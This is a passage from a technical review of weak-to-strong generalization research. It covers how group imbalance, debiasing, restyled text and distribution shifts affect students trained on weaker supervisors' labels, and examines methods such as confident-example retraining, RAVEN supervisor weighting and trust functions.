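A simplification in the proof weakens both results. Liu and colleagues define the group features as two clusters, one for each group, but their formula for the spread of these features treats them as a single cluster whose centre moves with the minority share. Two distant clusters spread the supervisor's training data more widely, which makes its estimates steadier. If we redo the first example with two clusters, for a student whose features do not separate the groups, the student's error is about 1.3 at a transfer share of 0.1, and the supervisor's is about 2.1. The gain still shrinks with the squared difference, but it does not vanish.

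The single cluster also leaves out a way bias can pass to the student. If both models can detect the group, even from different cues, the student can learn the supervisor's errors on that group. The fairness guarantee for dissimilar pairs is therefore probably too optimistic, and evidence that students can do worse than their supervisors has to come mainly from experiments.

### Experiments with image models

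Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, each with a misleading clue.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Minority share in original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background typical of the class | 0% |

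The experiments used ten pairs drawn from five pretrained image models and trained only a final classification layer on each model's fixed features. In each pair, the model with the lower accuracy on the task was the supervisor, even when it was the larger one. On BFFHQ, for example, DINOv2 supervised a version of CLIP built on a smaller network. The test sets were balanced.

When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the transfer set increased the student's gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of supervisor-student pair and dataset. The gain on the worst-off group increased in 29 of 30, excluding ImageNet-9, which has no clearly defined worst group. When the transfer set contained few or no minority examples, students could do much worse than their supervisors. On at least one dataset, they were behind by roughly 10 percentage points on the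 worst group, averaged over the pairs.

Other supervisors were trained on the original, imbalanced data. When the transfer set had the same imbalance, their students outperformed them on all four datasets, averaged over the pairs. Raising the minority share of the transfer set to one half reduced this gain in 32 of 40 combinations for average accuracy and in 22 of 30 for worst-group accuracy. The supervisors and test sets stayed the same, so a smaller gain means that adding minority examples made the student less accurate, in most cases even on the minority.

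A likely reason is that a supervisor trained on few landbirds over water mislabels many of them, so each one added to the transfer set has a high chance of being labeled wrongly. The pattern fits the theory, but about a quarter of the worst-group results did not follow it, so developers would need to check their own pair of models before deciding against a balanced transfer set.

The supervisor's data and the transfer set can differ in more than their group shares. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that students often do worse than their supervisors under other shifts too.

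### Retraining on confident examples

To reduce the damage, Liu and colleagues proposed a second round of training. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the transfer examples on which the student is most confident, and retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for these examples alone. They tried keeping between 20% and 100% of the examples. Retraining uses generalised cross-entropy, a loss that tolerates wrong labels better than ordinary cross-entropy:

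loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of only 1%, ordinary cross-entropy is about 4.6, and training pushes the student hard towards the label. With q = 0.7, the loss is about 1.4 and the push on the student's score is about 25 times weaker, so the label has little effect on the student.

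Liu and colleagues tested retraining where the mismatch is largest, with one dataset balanced and the other as imbalanced as the original data. Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases. The table gives the mean improvement as a percentage of an ordinary student's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 55% correct would count as 10%.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
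| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | Not defined |

The largest improvement, 32% on the worst group of Waterbirds, came when the supervisor's training data was imbalanced and the transfer set was balanced. There, the examples on which students were most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. Selecting them therefore undoes much of the balancing, bringing the group proportions closer to those in the supervisor's training data. Discarding minority examples could still help the minority group if many of those examples had wrong labels.

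Selection also mattered more than the new loss here. Retraining on the whole transfer set instead of the confident part lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset, while using ordinary cross-entropy instead of the new loss lowered it by at most 1 point. When the supervisor was balanced and the transfer set was not, selection and the new loss contributed more equally.

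On Waterbirds, retraining also did better than the auxiliary confidence loss. Its relative improvement was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in average accuracy and 3 to 4 points higher in worst-group accuracy. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since Liu and colleagues tried up to 14 combinations of settings for their own method but four values of α for the auxiliary loss.

Retraining doesn't require group labels, so it is easier to use than the fairness regulariser in the Pythia study. However, when the researchers needed validation data, they held out part of their balanced test data, and building a balanced dataset normally requires knowing the groups. Developers without such data might choose worse settings and see smaller improvements.

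### Debiasing when the teacher is the larger model

Liu and colleagues changed the data but not how the supervisor was trained. A developer could instead debias the supervisor by training it to ignore the misleading clue, and hope that the student learns to ignore it too. The closest evidence on language models is the distillation study by Cheng and colleagues, but its students were never larger than their teachers, so its results need to be interpreted with model size in mind.

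The models came in five sizes, which for BERT ranged from 2 layers to 24. The two language tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. In both tasks, many shared words in a pair can lead models to answer yes. The researchers measured reliance on such shortcuts by the spurious gap, the difference between a model's score on ordinary test examples and its score on examples where the shortcut fails.

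The smallest students lost the most of the debiasing effect, and a bigger teacher did not reliably help them. When no debiasing method was used, replacing a medium-sized teacher with the next size up widened the smallest students' gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a much more capable teacher. This should matter less when the student is the larger model.

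Another of their explanations, which could apply to students of any size, is that a debiased teacher usually keeps some of its bias and the student may amplify it. The student sees only the teacher's outputs, and a shortcut that still influences these outputs may be easier to learn than the reasoning behind the correct ones. Larger students sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the examples designed to defeat shortcuts, although they resisted other biases better. Students also got some hard examples right that their teachers got wrong, so a student can overcome bias on some examples where its teacher doesn't.

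Debiasing carried over best between models of similar size, which also agreed with each other most often. In Liu and colleagues' theory, by contrast, students gain more when their features differ from the teacher's. The two findings are compatible because a student that closely resembles its teacher copies the teacher's strengths along with its errors, so similarity helps if the teacher has been debiased well and hurts otherwise.

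Cheng and colleagues also tried three ways to improve the transfer. With standard distillation, the spurious gaps of teachers and students differed by 12.7 points on average.

| Method | Difference between teacher and student |
|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 12.7 |
| Less biased training data for both models | 8.2 |
| Distilling in steps through intermediate sizes | 9.9 |
| Starting the student from the teacher's weights | 11.5 |

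The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the sizes of the effects. A gap is the difference between two scores, and the reported differences between teacher and student on those scores are 5.1 and 7.3 points, so their gaps can differ by at most 12.4 points. Better data, the most effective method, is also the easiest to carry over to weak-to-strong training. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that improving only the transfer set could create the mismatch that hurts students, so the supervisor would need better data too.

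### What carries over to language models

All of Liu and colleagues' experiments on real data used images and kept the models' features fixed. This keeps the experiments close to the theory, but ordinary fine-tuning of a language model changes the whole network. A student whose features can change might learn to separate the core of a task from a misleading clue, or it might rely on the clue more. The argument about mismatched shares should broadly apply to text, since it depends on how errors vary between groups, not on the type of input. The sizes of the gains and losses will probably differ.

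Whether imbalance helps or hurts may depend on the model. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers to decide whether the sum of a list of whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. When the shortcut gave the right answer for half of the training examples, none of the two-layer models learned the real rule. When it was right for 90% of the examples, 77% of the two-layer models learned the rule and scored 100% on test examples designed to defeat the shortcut, but the imbalance trapped one-layer models on the shortcut.

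These models learned from true labels on an artificial task, so the result doesn't show what a weak supervisor would do. But it raises the possibility that the same imbalance harms a small supervisor and helps a larger student. A theory with fixed features can't capture that difference.

The Pythia study's fairness result may depend on where the transfer set comes from. The researchers took both the supervisor's training data and the transfer set from the Adult dataset, so high-earning women were presumably about equally rare in each, which is the favourable case in Liu and colleagues' theory. The unfavourable case would arise if a developer trained a supervisor on old census records and then collected a transfer set with many more high-earning women. The student might then be less accurate, even though the transfer set was more representative.

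## Robustness to restyled text: sentiment classification

A model that judges sentiment well in modern English may fail when the same opinion is expressed in unfamiliar words. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with SST-2, a widely used dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They trained models on these ordinary sentences and measured their accuracy on sentences rewritten in other styles.

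A film review might read, "The plot drags, but you will leave the cinema smiling." A Shakespearean version might read, "The tale doth creep, yet thou shalt quit the playhouse smiling." Both are positive, and a robust model should classify both as positive even if all its labelled examples were in modern English.

### Where the restyled sentences come from

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) created the restyled sentences for *DecodingTrust*, a broad set of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They produced ten versions of each of 872 sentences from SST-2. One version adds misspellings and extra spaces, and another swaps in Shakespearean words, such as "doth" for "do". The other eight paraphrase the whole sentence in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, each in a mild and a strong version. For the mild version, the paraphrasing model always picks the most probable next word,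 which keeps the sentence close to its original meaning. For the strong version, it sometimes picks less probable words, which makes the style stronger but changes the sentence more.

The table shows how accurately the two GPT models classified some of these versions without any examples of the task.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 87.4% | 93.8% |
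| Shakespearean words | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Shakespeare, mild paraphrase | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| Shakespeare, strong paraphrase | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Bible, strong paraphrase | 63.1% | 83.1% |

The versions differ in difficulty. Some of the mild paraphrases are hardly Shakespearean. An example in *aiXamine* (2025), a later test suite that reuses the data, ends with "a most refreshingly serious look at young women". A strong paraphrase can change what a sentence means, so its original label may be wrong, and some of the models' apparent errors may be faults in the data.

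Pawelczyk and colleagues removed the original versions of the restyled sentences from the ordinary SST-2 data and split the rest in half. They trained the supervisor on 95% of one half and used the remaining 5% to measure accuracy on ordinary sentences. The other half was the transfer set. Restyled sentences appeared only in the final test, so the supervisor never labelled one for the student.

### Adding noise to word embeddings

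A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The regulariser in this experiment adds a small random number to every entry in the list during training:

noisy embedding = e(x) + z, where z ~ N(0, λI)

loss = average over sentences of ℓ(f(e(x) + z), y)

Here e(x) is the embedding of the input x, f is the rest of the model and y is the label. The entries of the noise z are independent, each with mean zero and variance λ. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.002 for both models, so λ = 0.000004. In the third arm, the student trains with the same kind of noise, but on the supervisor's labels.

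The noise might help because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If a model has learned to give the same answer when the embedding of "good" moves a little, it may also give that answer for a close neighbour, such as "goodly". When the noise is small and the model's score changes roughly in a straight line over that distance, its average effect is close to that of an explicit penalty:

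average loss ≈ ordinary loss + (λ/2) · p(1 − p) · s²

Here p is the model's probability that the review is positive, and the slope s measures how steeply the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change as the embeddings move. The noise therefore penalizes large changes in the model's output in response to small changes in wording, especially when p is near 0.5.

The penalty is mild at the noise level used. Suppose a model is undecided, with p = 0.5, and s is 100. The noise typically shifts the log-odds by 0.002 × 100, or 0.2, which moves the probability from 50% to 55%. The noise adds only about 0.005 to an ordinary loss of 0.69. The same standard deviation may also disturb one model more than the other, because their embeddings can differ in scale and length.

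Restyling changes a sentence much more than the noise does. It replaces "you" with "thou", whose embedding may be far from that of "you", and it can reorder the sentence or add words. Even a misspelling often makes the model split a word into different pieces. Pawelczyk and colleagues also cite earlier research in which many methods for improving robustness to unfamiliar data proved unreliable, and ordinary fine-tuning was often hard to beat. But in their own experiment, the noise raised the supervisor's accuracy on restyled text. They don't mention a separate set of restyled sentences for choosing the noise level, so they probably chose it using the test sentences, which would make the results look slightly better than they should.

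### Results in the three arms

Robustness to restyled text is the only property that passed the study's test in all three arms, and the student was more robust than its supervisor in each.

Pawelczyk and colleagues report that when only the supervisor was regularised, it classified 72% of the restyled sentences correctly, while the student classified 75% correctly with or without the auxiliary confidence loss. When both models trained with noise, the student's lead was statistically significant. The auxiliary loss further improved fairness in that setup, but the researchers report no such improvement for robustness.

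The 410-million-parameter model's score of 75% matches GPT-3.5's average over the ten restyled versions in *DecodingTrust*, although GPT-3.5 had no training on this task and the two studies may have weighted the versions differently. The supervisor, with 14 million parameters, came within three points of that. A small model fine-tuned on ordinary sentences evidently learns much that carries over to restyled ones.

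However, accuracy on restyled text depends on both how well a model judges sentiment and how well it handles a change of style. A student that is three points more accurate than its supervisor on every kind of sentence judges sentiment better, but it loses just as much accuracy when the style changes. The drop in accuracy from ordinary to restyled sentences measures robustness more directly. By that measure, GPT-4 is more robust than GPT-3.5, since it lost 11 points on the strong Bible paraphrases and GPT-3.5 lost 26. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds of sentence, but their success test uses only the restyled ones.

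The student kept its lead when the supervisor had 70 million parameters and when the student had 1 billion. The larger supervisor also made its students noticeably more accurate on both restyled and ordinary sentences, and the 1-billion-parameter student improved more. With a student of 6.9 billion parameters, results under supervisor-only regularisation were inconsistent across fairness and the two kinds of robustness. The researchers do not say which of the three broke the pattern. The success in all three arms is therefore well established only for students of up to 1 billion parameters.

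### Did the student learn robustness from its supervisor?

The student may have learned more about style than the supervisor before fine-tuning began. Both models come from the Pythia family and were pretrained on the same text, but the student has 29 times as many parameters and can retain much more of it, including how people wrote in earlier centuries. If so, it needed the supervisor's labels to learn the task but not to become robust.

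The design of the experiment makes this quite likely, because the supervisor labels only ordinary sentences. Suppose training with noise makes a supervisor much better at classifying Shakespearean reviews but changes none of its answers on modern ones. A student trained only on those answers will receive exactly the same labels as the student of an ordinary supervisor. The supervisor's extra robustness can reach the student only through changes in its labels for ordinary sentences, for example if it relies less on single words and so makes different mistakes. Labels that include the supervisor's probabilities may carry a little more information.

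Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight labelled examples in the prompt and tested the models on the strong paraphrases. Their results also suggest that labels for ordinary sentences add fairly little to the robustness of a large pretrained model.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5, average over four styles | GPT-4, average over four styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 85.7% |
| In ordinary style | 72.1% | 87.7% |
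| In the style of the test | 77.0% | 88.7% |

Ordinary examples raised accuracy by only two to three points, while GPT-4 was already 16 points ahead of GPT-3.5 without any examples. But a model learns much less from eight examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning, and the small Pythia models presumably had more to learn about the task. The two GPT models also differ in more than their pretraining.

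*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared models on seven language datasets with realistic changes between training and test data. Pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, lost much less accuracy than earlier kinds of model. Larger pretrained transformers were not necessarily more robust, but more varied pretraining text could help.

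A result on chatbot preferences fits the same explanation. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, using supervisors with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters to label data for students with 8 billion. They then tested the supervisors and students on other preference datasets, which differed in prompts, answer styles and how people had judged the answers.

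Students trained only on the supervisor's labels beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 such tests. They led by an average of 2.4 percentage points on the unfamiliar datasets and 1.2 points on the dataset they had trained on. A student that merely copied its supervisor would not have this extra lead on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues still call these students fragile because they fell well short of what a large model could achieve on the unfamiliar datasets. But the researchers attribute only 1.15 points of this shortfall to the supervisor's labels. Most of the rest remained when a large model was trained on the original dataset's true labels.

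Le and colleagues also tried to preserve what students had learned in pretraining. Their method, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the supervisor's labels + λ · average squared difference between the internal states of the student and the frozen copy

With Llama models trained on one dataset of helpful answers, the penalty increased the student's lead over its supervisor from 1.5 to 8.2 points on one unfamiliar dataset and from 4.8 to 7.9 on another. The supervisor was the same, so the improvement came from changing how far the student moved from its pretrained state. Of the three penalties compared, the weakest worked best because stronger ones kept the student from learning the task. However, one Qwen student trained with the penalty was still 2.6 points behind its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

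### What the supervisor may still contribute

The best evidence that the labels affect accuracy on restyled text comes from changing the supervisor's size. The same pretrained student was more accurate on restyled sentences when its labels came from the 70-million-parameter supervisor instead of the 14-million-parameter one, and pretraining alone can't explain that difference. But the larger supervisor was probably also right more often on ordinary sentences, so its students may have learned sentiment better without becoming less sensitive to style.

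*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a mathematical model in which the student needs both its pretraining and the supervisor's labels. A task depends on an easy, specialised skill and a hard skill that is useful across many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy skill. The student already has the hard one from pretraining and learns the easy one from the supervisor's imperfect labels. In the sentiment experiment, the easy skill could be telling praise from criticism in film reviews, and the hard one could be understanding many styles of English. Too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard skill. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a single pass through the data in this experiment, which probably limited such forgetting.

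A student's advantage could also come from sources other than pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a student that starts from random weights and learns from a weak model's labels, so any advantage must arise during training. Yao and colleagues accept that architecture or strong regularisation can give a student an advantage without pretraining, but argue that pretraining is central for language models. A larger Pythia model might therefore have some advantage on restyled text simply because it can represent more complicated patterns.

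### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

To measure how much the supervisor's robustness contributes, researchers could train two supervisors that are equally accurate on ordinary sentences but differ on restyled ones. Each would label the same transfer set for an identical student. If the two students did equally well on restyled text, the supervisor's robustness would have added nothing. The first two arms of the Pythia study come close to this design, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not match the supervisors' accuracy on ordinary sentences. They also do not discuss which supervisor produced the more robust student.

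Researchers could measure how much pretraining contributes to robustness by training students from different pretraining snapshots on the same labels. If robustness comes from pretraining, students from later snapshots should lose less accuracy when the style changes than students from earlier ones, even when both are equally accurate on ordinary sentences.

The closest existing experiment is by Yao and colleagues, who studied pretraining snapshots. With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, only students from about the first 15 of 154 snapshots clearly failed to surpass their supervisor. A student's success closely tracked how well a linear classifier could predict the right answer from the snapshot's internal representations. Some link was expected, since the students were themselves linear classifiers on a frozen model. The tasks were judging which chatbot answers were more helpful or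 harmless, and the style of the text didn't change between training and test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the three-point lead on restyled reviews is due to pretraining.

Researchers could also test the models on a style invented after they were pretrained, such as a consistent respelling of English. If the student kept its lead on that text, pretraining on Shakespeare or the Bible could not explain the lead.

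## When the supervisor labels data unlike its own training data

In the film-review experiment, the supervisor labelled sentences like those it was trained on, and the data changed only at the final test. In practice, the data may change earlier, so that the supervisor labels examples unlike its training data. For example, a hospital might train a small model on scans from its old machine, then use it to label scans from a new machine so that a larger model can learn to read them.

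| | Supervisor's training data | Transfer set | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test shift | Old machine | Old machine | New machine |
| Labelling shift | Old machine | New machine | New machine |

Restyled text is a test shift, and the student of Pawelczyk and colleagues beat its supervisor there. Differing minority shares are one kind of labelling shift. Jeon and colleagues studied other kinds, in which the inputs themselves look different or come from another source. They measure the size of the shift by how much worse a model does on the new data:

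shift = average loss on the transfer set − average loss on data like the supervisor's training data

By this measure, data that are simply harder also count as shifted. That is reasonable here, because either way the supervisor's labels get worse.

### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. ImageNet-C contains the same kind of photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. Jeon and colleagues trained DINO ResNet50, a strong network pretrained without labels, on labels from AlexNet, an early and weaker image classifier. On clean photographs, the student recovered 74% of the performance gap. On corrupted photographs, it did worse than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 types.

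The count of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The student fell behind on 6 types with AlexNet as published, and on 14 when the researchers retrained AlexNet's final layer from several random starting points. The table shows some results from the second version, as percentages of photographs classified correctly.

| Corruption | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
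| Saturation | 44.3 | 47.7 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 35.7 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Contrast | 8.4 | 8.5 | 52.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7 | 3.9 | 40.1 |
| Glass blur | 9.6 | 7.8 | 31.8 |

The student never fell more than 2 points behind its supervisor, but the bigger problem is how little it gained. With true labels, the large network classified 52% of the contrast-altered photographs correctly, so it could evidently make sense of them. Training on AlexNet's labels brought out almost none of this ability, yet the result counts as a success because the student scored 0.1 points higher than AlexNet.

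Larger losses do occur. In one test on wildlife camera photographs, Jeon and colleagues trained each supervisor on different camera locations. The supervisors averaged 53.8% on new locations, and an ordinary student reached 48.4%.

### Reviews and medical questions

The failures were less severe on text. In Amazon-WILDS, the task is to predict sentiment from product reviews, and the shift is to new reviewers. For the medical test, the supervisor trained on questions from Indian medical exams (MedMCQA) and labelled questions from US exams (MedQA). Meditron is a family of medical language models. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes RAVEN, the researchers' own method, which the next part explains.

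| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Ordinary student | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Reviews: Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 66.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Reviews: Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| Medicine: Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 7B | 25.7 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
| Medicine: Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 70B | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 36.4 |

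The ordinary student beat its supervisor in all five pairs. Jeon and colleagues also tested the first two pairs with familiar reviewers. There, the student recovered 31% and 53% of the gap (PGR), compared with 11% and 30% with new reviewers. But its gains in points with familiar reviewers were about the same or smaller, at 0.5 and 0.9 compared with 0.4 and 1.4. PGR was lower with new reviewers mainly because the ceiling was further from the supervisor.

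The shift between reviewers was also mild. It lowered the supervisors' scores by only about 1.5 points, while some corruptions cut AlexNet's accuracy from over 50% to under 10%. The medical supervisor, by contrast, scored 25.7% on MedQA, which is hardly better than guessing because the questions usually offer four answers. The 7-billion-parameter Meditron did little better even with true labels, so its row is almost uninformative.

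### From helpfulness to harmlessness

Changing what the labels are supposed to measure can do more damage than changing the reviewer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of human judgements on which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, and another on which was more harmful. An answer can be both. A good plan for a bank robbery, for example, is helpful to the person who asked for it and harmful to others. Models trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other, and a supervisor that does this gives the student mostly reversed labels.

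Jeon and colleagues trained small Qwen models on the helpfulness judgements and had them choose the better answer in each pair from the harmlessness data. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these choices. GPT-4o compared each of this model's answers with a reference answer and picked the more harmless one.

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 59.8% |
| Ordinary student | 61.4% |
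| Student trained with RAVEN | 64.0% |
| Ceiling | 67.0% |

The student improved slightly on its supervisor, so the supervisors probably did not reverse most of the labels. When the supervisors had trained on harmlessness instead, the ordinary student's win rate was almost the same, at 61.5%. But the students in the shifted test had three times as much transfer data, which may have made the shift look less harmful than it was. In a second preference test, supervisors trained on judgements of summaries chose the more human-like of two chatbot answers. The ordinary student again had a higher win rate than its supervisor, 67.9% against 57.5%.

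### Weighting several supervisors

Supervisors that perform equally well on familiar data can perform very differently on unfamiliar data, even when only their random seeds differ. RAVEN uses this variation by learning which supervisors to rely on.

1. Researchers train several supervisors, usually three, on the same true labels with different random starting points.
2. Every supervisor labels the whole transfer set, giving a probability for each possible answer.
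3. In a warm-up phase, the student trains only on examples where all the supervisors give the same answer. Each supervisor has equal weight.
4. The student then trains on all the examples. Its target is a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities, and each training step adjusts both the student and the weights.

Both adjustments reduce the same loss:

loss = ℓ(student, θ₁ · label₁ + θ₂ · label₂ + θ₃ · label₃)

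Because the weights θ sum to 1, the cross-entropy loss equals the weighted average of three losses, one for each supervisor's labels. Lowering this loss therefore moves weight towards the supervisor whose labels agree best with the student.

Suppose a wildlife photograph shows a deer, the only possible answers are "deer" and "cow", and the student gives "deer" a probability of 80% after the warm-up. The last column shows the weights after one step with a learning rate of 0.1, rescaled to sum to 1.

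| Supervisor | Probability of "deer" | Loss against the student | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| B | 60% | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| C | 20% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

For supervisor A, the loss is −(0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2), or 0.36. The step raises the target probability of "deer" from 57% to 61%. The real learning rates were at least a hundred times smaller, so the weights moved gradually over many examples. If the weights eventually reached 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the target probability of "deer" would be 82%.

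This calculation uses no true labels, so if the student had wrongly favoured "cow" after the warm-up, supervisor C would have gained weight instead. The warm-up is meant to prevent this, but it can't when all the supervisors make the same mistake, because the student then learns that mistake from the examples they agree on.

For the preference test, Jeon and colleagues also had to change the loss. The student trains by direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The supervisors' scores normally decide only which answer counts as chosen, so the supervisors' weights do not appear in the loss. Jeon and colleagues added them by scaling the terms for the two answers. If the weighted supervisors are 80% confident in their choice, the method multiplies the chosen answer's term by 0.8 and the rejected answer's term by 0.2.

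### How much the weighting helps

The paper's headline gains of 55%, 57% and 33% are relative increases in PGR over the best competing methods. The gains are much smaller in percentage points of accuracy or win rate.

| Task | PGR, best competing method | PGR, RAVEN | Relative gain in PGR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.10 | 0.16 | 55% | About 2 |
| Text | 0.35 | 0.55 | 57% | 0.9 |
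| Preferences | 0.41 | 0.55 | 33% | 1.8 |

The image results cover wildlife photographs, tissue samples from different hospitals and satellite pictures from different years. Students trained with one supervisor averaged 46.8% on these datasets. Averaging three supervisors raised this to 49.8%, and the full method reached 52.0%, so more than half of the improvement came from just using several supervisors. On corrupted ImageNet, RAVEN's students beat their supervisors on 17 of the 19 corruption types, but often by less than a point.

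RAVEN's weights usually favoured the right supervisor. Jeon and colleagues also used true labels to identify the single best supervisor and trained students on it alone, but those students did no better on average than RAVEN's. However, the supervisors' accuracies tended to differ more when RAVEN picked the wrong supervisor than when it picked the right one, so its mistakes tended to occur where the choice mattered most.

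Such weights also have a theoretical limit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied linear students trained with squared error. These students filter out errors they cannot represent and copy the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same supervisor labels but different true answers. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which case applies, though a few true labels can.

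RAVEN uses a different loss, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. But it learns its weights from the same kind of information, and its success probably depends on the supervisors usually being right when they agree. Supervisors that differ only in their random starting points may make many of the same mistakes, and the researchers doubt that such supervisors capture the diversity of human experts.

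### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* describes a method for choosing among a single supervisor's labels. A language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) often contain signs of whether the answer is right, even when the model's stated confidence is misleading. The method trains a small network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether the answer is right.

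The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with true labels, and researchers mark each answer as right or wrong. A trust function learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of each answer. It then scores the supervisor's labels on the transfer set, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions, and scored labels on five other question sets. For mathematics, it was trained on one collection of problems and scored answers to another. The supervisors were general pretrained models, so the shift is between the trust function's training data and the transfer set. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. Within each row, all training sets were the same size.

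| Supervisor and student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Most trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: OLMo2 1B, OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge: Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Mathematics: Gemma3 1B, Llama3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

In the last row, the Llama student trained on unfiltered labels did slightly worse than its supervisor, which scored 43.5%, and worse than it had before training. With filtered labels, it nearly matched a student trained on true labels. Most of the cases in which students clearly beat those trained on true labels came from chess, where the test involved no distribution shift.

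The general-knowledge results may be too favourable. A common measure of such a filter is the probability that it scores a random correct label above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On this measure, the trust functions scored 0.996 to 1.000 on ARC and OpenBookQA, which supplied three of the five question sets, but only 0.69 to 0.85 on the other two. MMLU's large auxiliary training set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that set, as its reported size of about 100,000 questions suggests, the trust functions had already been trained on many of the right answers. The mathematics results don't have this particular problem.

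The method always needs some true labels, though not necessarily from the new data. In the chess experiments, 1,000 labelled examples were enough for a usable trust function, and 50,000 worked better. The new data must involve the same kind of task, since a trust function trained on chess scored only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also used true labels from the general-knowledge and mathematics transfer sets to decide how many examples to keep. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but a developer without such labels would have to guess how many to keep or label a small sample.

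Filtering also changes which examples the student trains on. On one set of competition problems, the easiest of five difficulty bands held only an eighth of the problems but accounted for more than half of the answers kept from the smallest Qwen3 supervisor. On shifted data, a filter might similarly discard the least familiar examples, leaving the student with few new kinds of examples to train on. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method that keeps more of the data by having the student label the questions it is predicted to answer correctly and the supervisor label the rest.

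### Why unfamiliar test data can still go well

A student can do well on unfamiliar test data and still fail when its supervisor labels unfamiliar data, because the labels get worse only in the second case. The film-review student could combine mostly correct labels with what it had learned about style in pretraining. When AlexNet labels blurred photographs, the student may recognise what they show, but training pushes it towards AlexNet's wrong answers.

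How the supervisor's errors are distributed matters as well as how many there are. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 blurred photographs of dogs and gets 40 right. If the 60 errors are scattered over dozens of other animals, "dog" is still by far the most common label, and the student can learn it. But if the supervisor labels all 60 "seal", the student will probably learn to call blurred dogs seals.

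*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) generalizes this argument, showing that a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes when it can't fit them without making further errors. A student can easily fit a consistent mistake, such as confusing blurred dogs and seals, but has trouble fitting scattered ones. The theory also covers students that do well on kinds of examples left out of training, which is close to what happened with restyled text.

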